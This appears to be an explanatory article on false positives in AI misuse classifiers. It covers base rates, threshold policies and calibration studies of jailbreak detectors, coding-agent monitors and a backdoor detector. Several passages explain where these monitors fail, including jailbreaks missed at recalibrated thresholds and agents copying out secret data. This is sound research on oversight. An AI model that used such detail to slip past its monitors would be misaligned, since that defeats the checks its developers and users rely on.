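# Do AI misuse and anomaly classifiers produce more false positives over time?

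## False positives, base rates and the ways false alarms can grow

A misuse classifier automatically scores requests to an AI model, the model's outputs, whole sessions or user accounts for prohibited use, and flags any that score above a threshold. Developers such as Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT) run these classifiers to catch people who want help with weapons or computer break-ins. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags.

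False positives can grow in three ways as a classifier stays in service: their number can rise, the classifier can flag a larger share of harmless items, or a larger share of its flags can be wrong. People often treat these as one quantity, but they can move in opposite directions, so whether false positives grow depends partly on which one is measured.

### From score to flag

Anthropic defines a classifier as an AI system that automatically categorizes content. Developers usually start with written rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a "constitution" of such rules in ordinary language, under which the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them.

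The trained classifier then scores new text. OpenAI offers other companies a moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several harm categories, such as violence or self-harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* describes a software wrapper around that service that fails a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and OpenAI flags neither text, a text that scores 0.83 fails and one that scores 0.79 passes, though their scores differ by only 0.04.

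Developers choose what happens after a flag. OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer or acting against the account, and advises customers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 uses a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. A biology flag sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In serious cases, investigators ban the account.

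Sometimes a flag only triggers a second check. Anthropic built a two-stage system in which a first classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Because the first stage only escalates exchanges and never refuses them, it can produce more false positives without disrupting users. A count of false positives in such a system needs to specify the stage.

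An anomaly detector flags whatever differs from normal traffic, without a definition of the harm it is meant to find. The distinction comes from intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in computer logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) contrasted anomaly detection with what he called policy detection, in which someone decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable. A misuse classifier is a kind of policy detection. The warning signs he quotes from an early report on anomalies include use outside normal hours and an abnormal frequency of use, neither of which is harmful in itself. An account that sends thousands of requests at three in the morning may be in use by a thief with a stolen password, or by a firm that has moved a routine job to the night. Both are unusual, but a flag on the firm is a false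 positive.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) notes that anomaly detection promises to catch novel attacks, but that an attacker may gradually train the system to accept his activity as normal. Detection based on predetermined signatures catches known attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones.

### The rates, from one table

In this example with invented numbers, a misuse classifier scores 100,000 requests in a day. Assume for now that somebody knows whether each request is misuse.

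| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 98,200 | 100,000 |

All the usual rates come from these cells.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | harmful requests ÷ all requests | 1% |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless ÷ all harmless | 1% |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | flagged harmful ÷ all harmful | 81% |
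| Precision | flagged harmful ÷ all flagged | 45% |
| Share of wrong flags (one minus precision) | flagged harmless ÷ all flagged | 55% |
| Flag rate | all flagged ÷ all requests | 1.8% |

On the same day, the classifier flags one harmless request in a hundred and more than half of its flags are wrong. The first figure divides the 990 false positives by all harmless requests, and the second divides them by all flags. Even specialists sometimes use the same term for both. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate as the chance that harmless activity sets off an alarm, but a page later writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, which is the share of alarms that are wrong.

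Refusal rates and fallback rates are flag rates, which count both correct and wrong flags. If one rises, the cause may be more false positives or more misuse.

The classifier's current threshold gives it a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 81%. This pair of values is its operating point, and it changes with the threshold. As Axelsson points out, a detector that flags every event as an intrusion has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, and a detector that never raises an alarm has zero for both. Between those extremes, a looser threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

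Now let the circumstances change, with recall fixed at 81%.

| Situation | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | False positives | False-positive rate | Share of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting day | 99,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1% | 55% |
| Misuse falls to a tenth | 99,000 | 100 | 990 | 1% | 92% |
| Misuse falls to a tenth, better classifier | 99,000 | 100 | 495 | 0.5% | 86% |
| Misuse rises fivefold, worse classifier | 99,000 | 5,000 | 1,980 | 2% | 33% |
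| All traffic triples, better classifier | 297,000 | 3,000 | 1,485 | 0.5% | 38% |

When misuse falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the classifier still flags 990 harmless users, but the share of flags that are wrong rises from 55% to 92%. If the developer also halves the false-positive rate, the classifier flags half as many harmless users, but the share of wrong flags is still higher than it was at the start. Conversely, a wave of misuse can make a classifier look more trustworthy to reviewers even as it gets worse and flags twice as many harmless users. A growing service can also halve its false-positive rate and still produce 50% more false positives.

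A complaint that false alarms are increasing may therefore be true for a user and false for a reviewer on the same day.

### Who decides that a flag was wrong

The table requires knowing which requests are harmful. In practice, the standard for that could be the written policy, a human reviewer's judgment or the user's real intent.

Anthropic uses the policy to decide what counts as a classifier error. A false positive is a flag on content outside the scope of the classifier's rules, and a false negative is a miss on content inside that scope. The scope is hard to define in biology because much of the field is dual use, meaning it can serve beneficial or harmful purposes. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

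The three standards can lead to different judgments of the same request. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, as the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. Gain-of-function research genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, and this work concerned the virus's ability to spread and to evade immunity.

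The flag was correct under the policy, since the classifier is meant to block high-risk research of this kind whatever its purpose. Anthropic's reviewers also upheld it, on wider grounds. They acknowledged that similar research could lead to better vaccines, but they were worried partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. After further investigation, the company banned the associated accounts. A reviewer who saw the scientific text without the institute's name might have decided otherwise.

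Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its case studies meant harm. Jacob Klein of Anthropic says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company does not know whether anyone meant to weaponize the research. If the applicants wanted only a vaccine, the flag was correct under the policy but a false positive for harmful intent.

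A user who objects to being flagged is presumably thinking of their own intent, which a developer can rarely check. Anthropic concedes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. Developers therefore have to count false positives using the policy or reviewers' labels, either of which can change while the classifier stays the same.

### Six causes of growth

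1. Traffic grows. If harmful and harmless requests both double, the 990 false positives become 1,980, while the false-positive rate stays at 1% and the share of wrong flags at 55%. Only the count moves. This is the least alarming cause, though a review team of fixed size will feel it.

2. The base rate changes. Statisticians speak of label shift when harmful items become rarer or commoner while harmful and harmless items each keep their own character. The share of wrong flags rises as misuse becomes rarer, by an amount that Bayes' theorem gives exactly. The false-positive rate does not move, and the count barely does. Such a shift needs no fall in misuse, because harmless traffic can simply outgrow it. Axelsson expected this of computer logs: faster machines would produce more records, and he doubted that intrusions would keep pace.

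3. Harmless traffic changes its character. A university course may send thousands of students to a chatbot with questions about viruses, phrased much like the questions that the classifier learned to flag. Such a traffic shift raises the false-positive rate, and the count and the share of wrong flags rise with it unless volume or misuse changes too. Axelsson warned designers against rules that harmless activity might trip, including activity not yet known when they write the rule. Anomaly detectors are especially exposed, since a new habit is by definition a departure from the old normal. Harmless traffic can also drift away from the boundary, and then all three quantities fall.

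4. The developer updates the classifier or the model it monitors. The same harmless text may now score higher or lower, so the false-positive rate can move either way, and the other two quantities usually follow it. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Thresholds can also go stale. OpenAI introduced a moderation model with newly calibrated scores, and OpenAI now tells customers that it plans continuous upgrades, after which rules based on the scores may need recalibration. Changes to the monitored model matter wherever the classifier reads outputs. A refusal that discusses the harmful content can itself trigger a flag, so a model that began to explain its refusals at length could set off more of them.

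5. The developer lowers the threshold or widens the written policy. Suppose a lower threshold lifts recall from 81% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. On the starting day's traffic the count rises from 990 to 2,970 and the share of wrong flags from 55% to 77%. Developers sometimes accept this on purpose. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that it blocks out of caution, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider policy is harder to score, because it also changes which items count as harmful. By the old policy all three quantities rise; by the new one many of the extra flags are correct, and the quantities may not rise at all. A narrower policy complicates comparison in the same way: Anthropic attributed part of a fall in false positives on Fable 5.1 to a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities.

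6. Reviewers judge more strictly. Psychologists have proposed one mechanism, prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as its clear examples become rare. The first effect on the records is misleading. If reviewers begin to call 270 of the 990 harmless flagged requests harmful, the recorded count drops to 720 and the recorded share of wrong flags from 55% to 40%, and the recorded false-positive rate falls too, although the classifier has not changed. The growth comes later, if the developer retrains the classifier on the stricter labels. It then flags more requests that the original standard would have cleared, and by that standard the count and the false-positive rate rise, usually along with the share of wrong flags.

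## What probability theory predicts when misuse is rare

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how the base rate affects precision. Take a classifier with recall r and false-positive rate f, on traffic in which a share b of the sessions is harmful. Correct flags then make up b × r of all sessions and false positives make up (1 − b) × f, so

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

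Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful sessions and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 47%. If misuse falls to 1 in 10,000, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful sessions and 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The classifier produces only one more false positive a day than before, but precision falls to about 8%, so reviewers find misuse in about one flag in twelve instead of nearly one in two. The review queue also shrinks from 1,899 flags a day to 1,090, because there are 810 fewer correct flags.

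Doing the same calculation in odds makes it easier to see which rate matters. Before any flag, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by r ÷ f, here 900, giving 900 to 999, or slightly worse than even. At the lower base rate, the multiplier is still 900 but the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, so precision is only 8%. Better recall would help little, because even a classifier that caught every harmful session would raise precision only to 9%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15%, and cutting that rate to a tenth would bring it back to 47%.

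When misuse declines, the number of false positives barely changes because harmless sessions already made up nearly all of the traffic. In medicine, where the people tested often have the disease, the number can change a lot. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, an article on tuberculosis testing, considers 1,000 hypothetical people and a test that wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. The test produces 10 false positives when 80% of the group is ill and 40 when 20% is ill. A decline in misuse could raise the number of false positives in this way only if misuse had made up a large share of traffic.

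### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this idea to intrusion detection by imagining a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. He then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and asked how low the false alarm rate would have to be.

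With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of the alarms are genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are genuine. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the installation gets 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are genuine even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions.

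He also thought that a security officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection.

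When Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. At those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be genuine. All the anomaly detectors in his comparison missed the requirement by at least a factor of ten, while a few other systems came close to it. Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. It suits brief attacks better than the long misuse of a stolen account, which would leave traces in many more records. But his conclusion would still hold if intrusions were ten times as common, because a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would leave five alarms in six false.

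### A benchmark result at a lower base rate

Tests of AI monitors often contain a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic does. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for AI coding agents, which carry out programming tasks in steps such as writing a file or running a command. The monitor checks each step before the agent executes it, and a run counts as flagged if any of its steps is flagged. The monitor they judged best overall uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each step is safe. It flagged 95.4% of 108 runs in which the agent did something unauthorized, such as copying out secret data, and 5.6% of 108 clean runs.

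Half of those runs were harmful, so about 94% of the monitor's flags were correct. Felicia and colleagues then used Bayes' theorem to project a precision of 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of harmful runs in their larger test collection. The 60% was calculated rather than measured, and the 8.1% was chosen when the collection was built. If one run in a thousand is harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate give a precision of about 1.7%, or one correct flag in sixty.

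The same projection for two other monitors in the benchmark shows how much depends on the false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, half of runs harmful | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 94% | 60% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini as judge | 88% | 0.9% | 99% | 90% | 8.9% |
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 53% | 8.9% | 0.1% |

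The two language models have almost the same precision on the balanced test. At a base rate of 0.1%, however, a flag from o4-mini, also an OpenAI model, is about five times as likely to be correct as one from the other model, though o4-mini misses more of the harmful runs. The text patterns flag harmless runs nearly as often as harmful ones, so their precision is barely above the base rate.

These projections rest on very few false positives. The 5.6% rate comes from six flagged runs out of 108 clean ones, and the 0.9% rate from one. The 95% confidence interval for six in 108 is about 2.6% to 11.6%, which puts the GPT-4.1-mini monitor's precision at a base rate of 0.1% between 0.8% and 3.6%. The choice of clean runs matters even more. On a larger set built from the scenarios used to develop the benchmark, the same monitor flagged 36.4% of the clean runs and caught only 62% of the harmful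 ones. With those rates, its precision at a base rate of 8.1% would be 13% instead of 60%. Felicia and colleagues consider the clean runs in the larger set artificially hard for the monitor and prefer the 5.6% figure.

### What happens if the threshold moves

In these calculations, the threshold stays fixed as misuse declines. If developers adjust it instead, the number of false positives may rise, fall or stay level, depending on the rule they follow.

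One rule is to minimize expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for a classifier whose score is a true probability. If correct decisions cost nothing, the classifier should flag an item when its probability of being harmful is at least

cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold for flagging is 5%, and most of the sessions near it will be harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank may rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Refusing a legitimate customer costs the bank $20, and approving a fraudulent payment costs it the full amount. The bank also gains $20 from stopping a fraud and earns 2% on a good payment. It should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $100 payment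 only above about 15%. By the same logic, a developer would flag possible weapons research at a lower probability than possible spam.

When the base rate changes, a score that was a correct probability becomes wrong. Elkan gives a formula for correcting it without retraining the classifier, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives an equivalent one for any number of categories. With two categories, the developer multiplies the odds implied by the score by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. If misuse falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a session that scored 50% now has a 9% chance of being harmful. To keep flagging sessions at a true probability of 5%, the developer has to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score from 5% to about 35%.

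Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of items from two categories, then applied it to samples in which one category made up only 10%. It classified 90.1% of items correctly without the correction, 94.0% with it, and 93.6% when the new base rate had to be estimated from the unlabelled sample. This supports the method, but at a base rate 100 times as high as 1 in 1,000. Accuracy is also a poor measure when misuse is very rare, because if 1 in 10,000 items is misuse, a classifier that flags nothing is right 99.99% of the time.

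The correction assumes pure label shift. The table below is based on the same assumption and compares four threshold policies as misuse falls tenfold. It uses the earlier example of a service with a million sessions a day. We assume that the scores of harmless and harmful sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Policy | False positives a day | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision |
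|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall, any policy | 999 | 0.1% | 90% | 47% |
| Fixed threshold | 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 8% |
| Lowest expected cost (a miss costs 19 times a false positive) | about 150 | 0.015% | 77% | 34% |
| Fixed number of reviews (1,899 a day) | about 1,810 | 0.18% | 93% | 5% |
| Fixed recall of 90% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 8% |

The exact figures depend on the bell curves, but the direction of each change does not, provided that higher scores mean a greater chance of harm. A developer who minimizes expected loss raises the threshold as misuse becomes rarer, because each flag is less likely to prevent harm. Raising it cuts false positives by 85%, but the classifier then misses 23 of the remaining 100 harmful sessions instead of 10. If a single miss could be catastrophic, the developer may reject that trade, which amounts to assigning a greater loss to each miss.

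Fixing the number of reviews has the opposite effect. Suppose a team always examines the 1,899 highest-scoring sessions of the day. Before the fall in misuse, 900 of them are harmful. Afterwards, about 810 of those are gone, and nearly all the sessions that replace them are harmless. False positives rise by about 80%, even though the classifier and the behavior of harmless users haven't changed. A manager who judges a review team by the number of cases it handles may create this pattern without noticing.

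A fixed recall target gives the same result as a fixed threshold only while the remaining misuse is as easy to recognize as before. It probably becomes harder to recognize, since a developer is likely to ban the most obvious offenders first. If the scores of the remaining harmful sessions shift toward those of harmless sessions by half a standard deviation, keeping recall at 90% requires a much lower threshold, and false positives rise to about 4,800 a day. A fixed threshold would avoid that increase but miss more harmful sessions, and fixed thresholds have failed in other ways in tests on unfamiliar traffic.

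A developer can also leave the threshold alone and change the response to a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from a dilemma that follows from Axelsson's argument. Acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The article proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding to a signal. Waiting for a second flag might help, though two flags on the same person are rarely independent. A virologist who sets off the classifier on Monday, for example, will probably do so again on Tuesday. If the flags were independent, each would multiply the odds of harm by 900, and an account that started at 1 in 10,000 would have odds of about 81 to 1 after the second.

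### How small rates build up over long sessions

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one item. Axelsson used ten log records per event and said the choice needed more study. A chatbot developer could count single exchanges (a user's message and the reply) or whole sessions, and the two give very different rates.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and one flag is enough to flag the session. If the exchanges are independent, a harmless session of 200 exchanges has about a 90.5% chance (0.9995^200) of passing without a flag, so the classifier wrongly flags about 9.5% of such sessions. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, precision would be only about 1%, even if the classifier caught every harmful session. To wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless sessions, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about five harmless exchanges in a million.

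Longer sessions can thus raise false positives even if the classifier and its false positive rate per exchange stay the same. The same classifier flags 2.5% of harmless sessions with 50 exchanges and 39% of those with 1,000. If users move from short questions to day-long programming tasks, the classifier will wrongly flag more of them.

The coding-agent benchmark, whose runs average 12.7 steps, offers a rough comparison. If every step had the same, independent chance of a false positive, the benchmark's 5.6% false-positive rate per run would imply a rate of about 0.45% per step, and a clean run of 200 steps would have a 60% chance of being flagged. Felicia and colleagues did not test runs that long, and their monitor's errors are probably not independent, because it rereads the five preceding steps each time it judges a new one.

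Dependence between exchanges does not change the average number of wrong flags, which remains one per ten harmless sessions of 200 exchanges, but it changes how many sessions receive them. For example, the classifier might flag one exchange in ten in the 0.5% of harmless sessions that deal with virology, and none in the rest. The overall rate per exchange would still be 0.05%, but the classifier would flag only 0.5% of harmless sessions instead of 9.5%, and a flagged user would get about 20 flags. In the extreme case, where the classifier flags either every exchange in a session or none, it would flag 0.05% of harmless sessions.

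Independent errors therefore affect close to the largest possible number of people. When errors cluster, most users have none and a few have many, and those few are likely to have more in their next session. A developer who knows only the error rate per exchange cannot tell whether the errors are independent or clustered.

Long sessions can also inflate measured recall. A monitor that checks a harmful run many times may flag it by accident before anything harmful happens, and a test that accepts any flag on the run will count this as a detection. In the benchmark, the 847 text patterns flagged 86% of harmful runs, but more than three-quarters of those alerts came while the agent was still doing legitimate work. The GPT-4.1-mini monitor fired too early in only 7% of its detections.

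### Does the false-positive rate stay the same when misuse becomes rarer?

Everything above treats the false-positive rate as independent of the base rate. This is true under pure label shift, where the share of harmful cases changes but the mix of cases within the harmful and benign groups doesn't. When Felicia and colleagues varied the share of harmful runs in their larger set from 2% to 20%, the GPT-4.1-mini monitor's false-positive rate stayed at 36.4%. In real populations, the share of harmful cases seldom changes without other changes in the mix.

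Medicine has the most evidence on this. Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for the share of healthy people whom a test clears, which is one minus the false-positive rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, an introductory article, advises treating both as stable for practical purposes, though it acknowledges that they may vary indirectly with prevalence. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the assumption of stability to Ledley and Lusted, who assumed that both measures depend on the disease, not on the population tested. The same paper calls this false, because most tests apply a cutoff to a continuous measurement and the severity of a disease differs between populations.

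Medical researchers have checked the assumption that a test's sensitivity and specificity don't vary with prevalence against published results. Across 23 meta-analyses that pooled 416 studies, 8 showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity, and in all 8 a higher prevalence went with a lower specificity. In one of them, on a scan for blood clots in the lungs, specificity was 97% where 25% of patients had clots and 58% where 82% did. A later comparison of 6,909 studies also found that higher prevalence was linked to lower specificity. The odds that a test would correctly clear a healthy person were 53% lower in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence than in the quarter with the lowest. A difference of that size would raise a false-positive rate of 5% to about 10%.

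A diagnostic test's false-positive rate tends to be higher where the disease is more common. If misuse behaves the same way, the false-positive rate should be somewhat lower when misuse falls and higher during a wave of misuse.

The most likely explanation is that illness is a matter of degree. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as everything above a cut-off on a continuous trait, much as doctors diagnose diabetes from blood sugar. False positives are most common among healthy people just below the cut-off. If the whole population shifts downward, there are fewer patients and fewer people just below the cut-off, so specificity rises. Sensitivity falls because a larger share of the remaining patients have mild disease. In this model, both measures can vary by 30% as prevalence changes.

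The way studies are done may also explain the differences. Specialist clinics see people whom another doctor already suspected of being ill, so even their healthy patients resemble sick ones. Someone who reads scans in a clinic where disease is common may expect to find it. The reference diagnosis may also be wrong, which can distort the results in either direction. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes a trial design in which missed cases make specificity appear to rise with prevalence. The researchers who did the smaller comparison said they could not claim that prevalence causes the differences.

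The effect on the false-positive rate depends on why misuse became rarer. If a ban removes a few persistent offenders, ordinary users will keep asking the same questions, so the rate should stay the same. If public interest in a dangerous subject fades, harmful requests and harmless but borderline ones may decline together, and the rate should fall. If the base rate drops because many new harmless users arrive, the false-positive rate could rise or fall, depending on what they ask.

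The medical evidence gives little reason to expect false positives to fall much as misuse becomes rarer, when it is already rare. In the 416 studies, the median prevalence was 37%, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person fell on average by about 2% for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. A drop in misuse from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the medical trend extended that far down, which nobody has shown, it would remove about two of the service's 1,000 daily false positives, whereas keeping precision at 47% would require removing about 900.

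## Tests of detectors on traffic they were not calibrated on

A developer can directly set a detector's threshold, but not its false-positive rate. To calibrate the detector, they use a sample of harmless items to estimate which threshold will give the rate they want.

1. Score a set of harmless items, such as 200 ordinary prompts.
2. Put the threshold at the score that cuts off the chosen share. For a rate of 5%, it goes just below the tenth-highest score, so that the classifier flags ten of the 200. In statistical terms, the threshold for a rate α is the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores.
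3. Score a new set of harmless items and count the flags. With 500 new prompts, about 25 flags would confirm the 5% rate, while 118 flags would mean that the real rate is 23.6%.

The method assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration items, and methods that guarantee a false positive rate make some version of the same assumption. Even when it holds, the rate on new items can differ from the target by chance, because the threshold depends on only a few of the highest calibration scores. With 200 prompts and a target of 1%, it depends on the top two or three.

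### Jailbreak detectors on curated and real prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, carried out the third step with prompts from real chatbot users. They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to produce something it would otherwise refuse. Four of their five detectors use the internal state of the model as it processes a prompt:

- MTK compares that state, layer by layer, with the states that 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts produce.
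- GradSafe compares gradients, the changes to the model that training on the prompt would cause.
- HiddenDetect measures internal signals related to refusal.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, using the same 1,600 reference prompts as MTK.

The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures only how unlikely the prompt's text is under a language model. The researchers ran each detector on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), for 20 combinations.

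Each detector's threshold was first set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, the detector MTK's false-positive rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, 19 exceeded 5% on ToxicChat, and 19 did so on WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts.

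The next table gives the range across the four models for the other detectors. The recall figures are averages over twelve families of jailbreaks.

| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False-positive rate on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 15.2–25.6% | 76.5–95.4% | 40.3–70.5% |
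| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 9.6–28.6% | 74.4–85.6% | 35.0–69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 1.6–12.0% | 3.7–77.2% | 8.5–52.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 15.6–16.6% | 22.6–35.7% | 12.1–25.2% |

The one exception on both collections was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 2.6% and 1.6% of harmless prompts. Its threshold was too high for real traffic, and it caught fewer than 4% of the attacks.

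Little of this is due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with only 200 calibration prompts, chance could produce a false positive rate of up to about 9% even if real prompts resembled Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that rate. They also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, and it still flagged fewer harmless prompts than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of calibration prompts mattered more than the number.

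MTK and the linear probe may have exceeded the target partly because Dolly supplied 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which pulled the threshold down. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded the target on all four models, and their reference data does not include Dolly.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation. An automatic process labeled the WildChat prompts as harmless, so some of the apparent false positives may be real misuse. The researchers removed prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak and found little change, though this would not catch subtler misuse. Label errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. For a detector with a true false positive rate of 5% to have a measured rate of 20%, about one in six supposedly harmless prompts would have to be misuse, and the detector would have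 to flag all of them.

The researchers then set the thresholds on about 1,000 real prompts from ToxicChat. With these thresholds, MTK flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of other ToxicChat prompts, close to the target. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either one, though not perfectly.

Recall fell as a result. On Llama-2, the linear probe's average dropped from 95% to 71%. The probe had never been able to catch 95% of attacks while flagging only 5% of real users' harmless prompts, although the Dolly test had suggested it could.

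The higher false-positive rate on ToxicChat lowers the probe's precision. From the Dolly results, a developer would expect a flag to multiply the odds of an attack by about 19 (95.4% ÷ 5%). On ToxicChat, where the false-positive rate was 19.8%, a flag multiplied them by only about 5. Recalibration brought the multiplier back to about 18, but the probe then missed 29% of the attacks instead of 5%.

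For some attacks, a small change in the threshold greatly changed the share caught. One family of jailbreaks appends an optimized string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of these attacks at the recalibrated threshold, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a slightly lower threshold, it caught all of them, with a false-positive rate of 7.6%. A developer who learned of such an attack would be tempted to accept about two more false positives per hundred harmless prompts. A stricter false-positive target means missing more attacks. At a target of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

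Those recall figures are for published jailbreaks that had not been tailored to the detectors. The researchers also adapted some of the detectors themselves, so the study is better evidence that calibration fails to transfer than of how the products rank.

### Bad thresholds and bad signals

Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC does not depend on the threshold above which items are flagged, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still flag far too many harmless items.

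*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) found this with an anomaly detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to behavior chosen by an attacker. Some services speed up a large model by having a small one propose the next few words, which the large model accepts or rejects. When a query triggers a backdoor, the large model's output departs from the small model's predictions, so the large model usually rejects more of the proposals. SpecGuard flags a query if its acceptance rate is too far from the average for clean traffic.

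The average acceptance rate on clean traffic ranged from about 68% for summaries to 83% for mathematics problems, with chat and programming in between. The large model has fewer plausible next words in mathematics, so the small model predicts the next word correctly more often. If acceptance rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points for both tasks (an invented figure), a threshold that flags 5% of clean mathematics queries would flag about 44% of clean summaries.

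The acceptance rate still separated triggered queries from clean ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for chat, mathematics and programming, and 0.87 for summaries. On average, it was far lower for triggered queries than for any clean workload. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the detector and recalibrating the threshold on recent traffic from the service where it runs.

New thresholds cannot fix every detector. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail against malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. DonkeyRail scores an agent's reply by how much text it shares with emails the agent has retrieved, since an agent may copy a malicious instruction into its reply. Xiao collected 192 harmless replies from each of two language models, Luna and Sol, and chose thresholds that allowed at most three alerts per model.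 Neither model's replies triggered any alerts at those thresholds.

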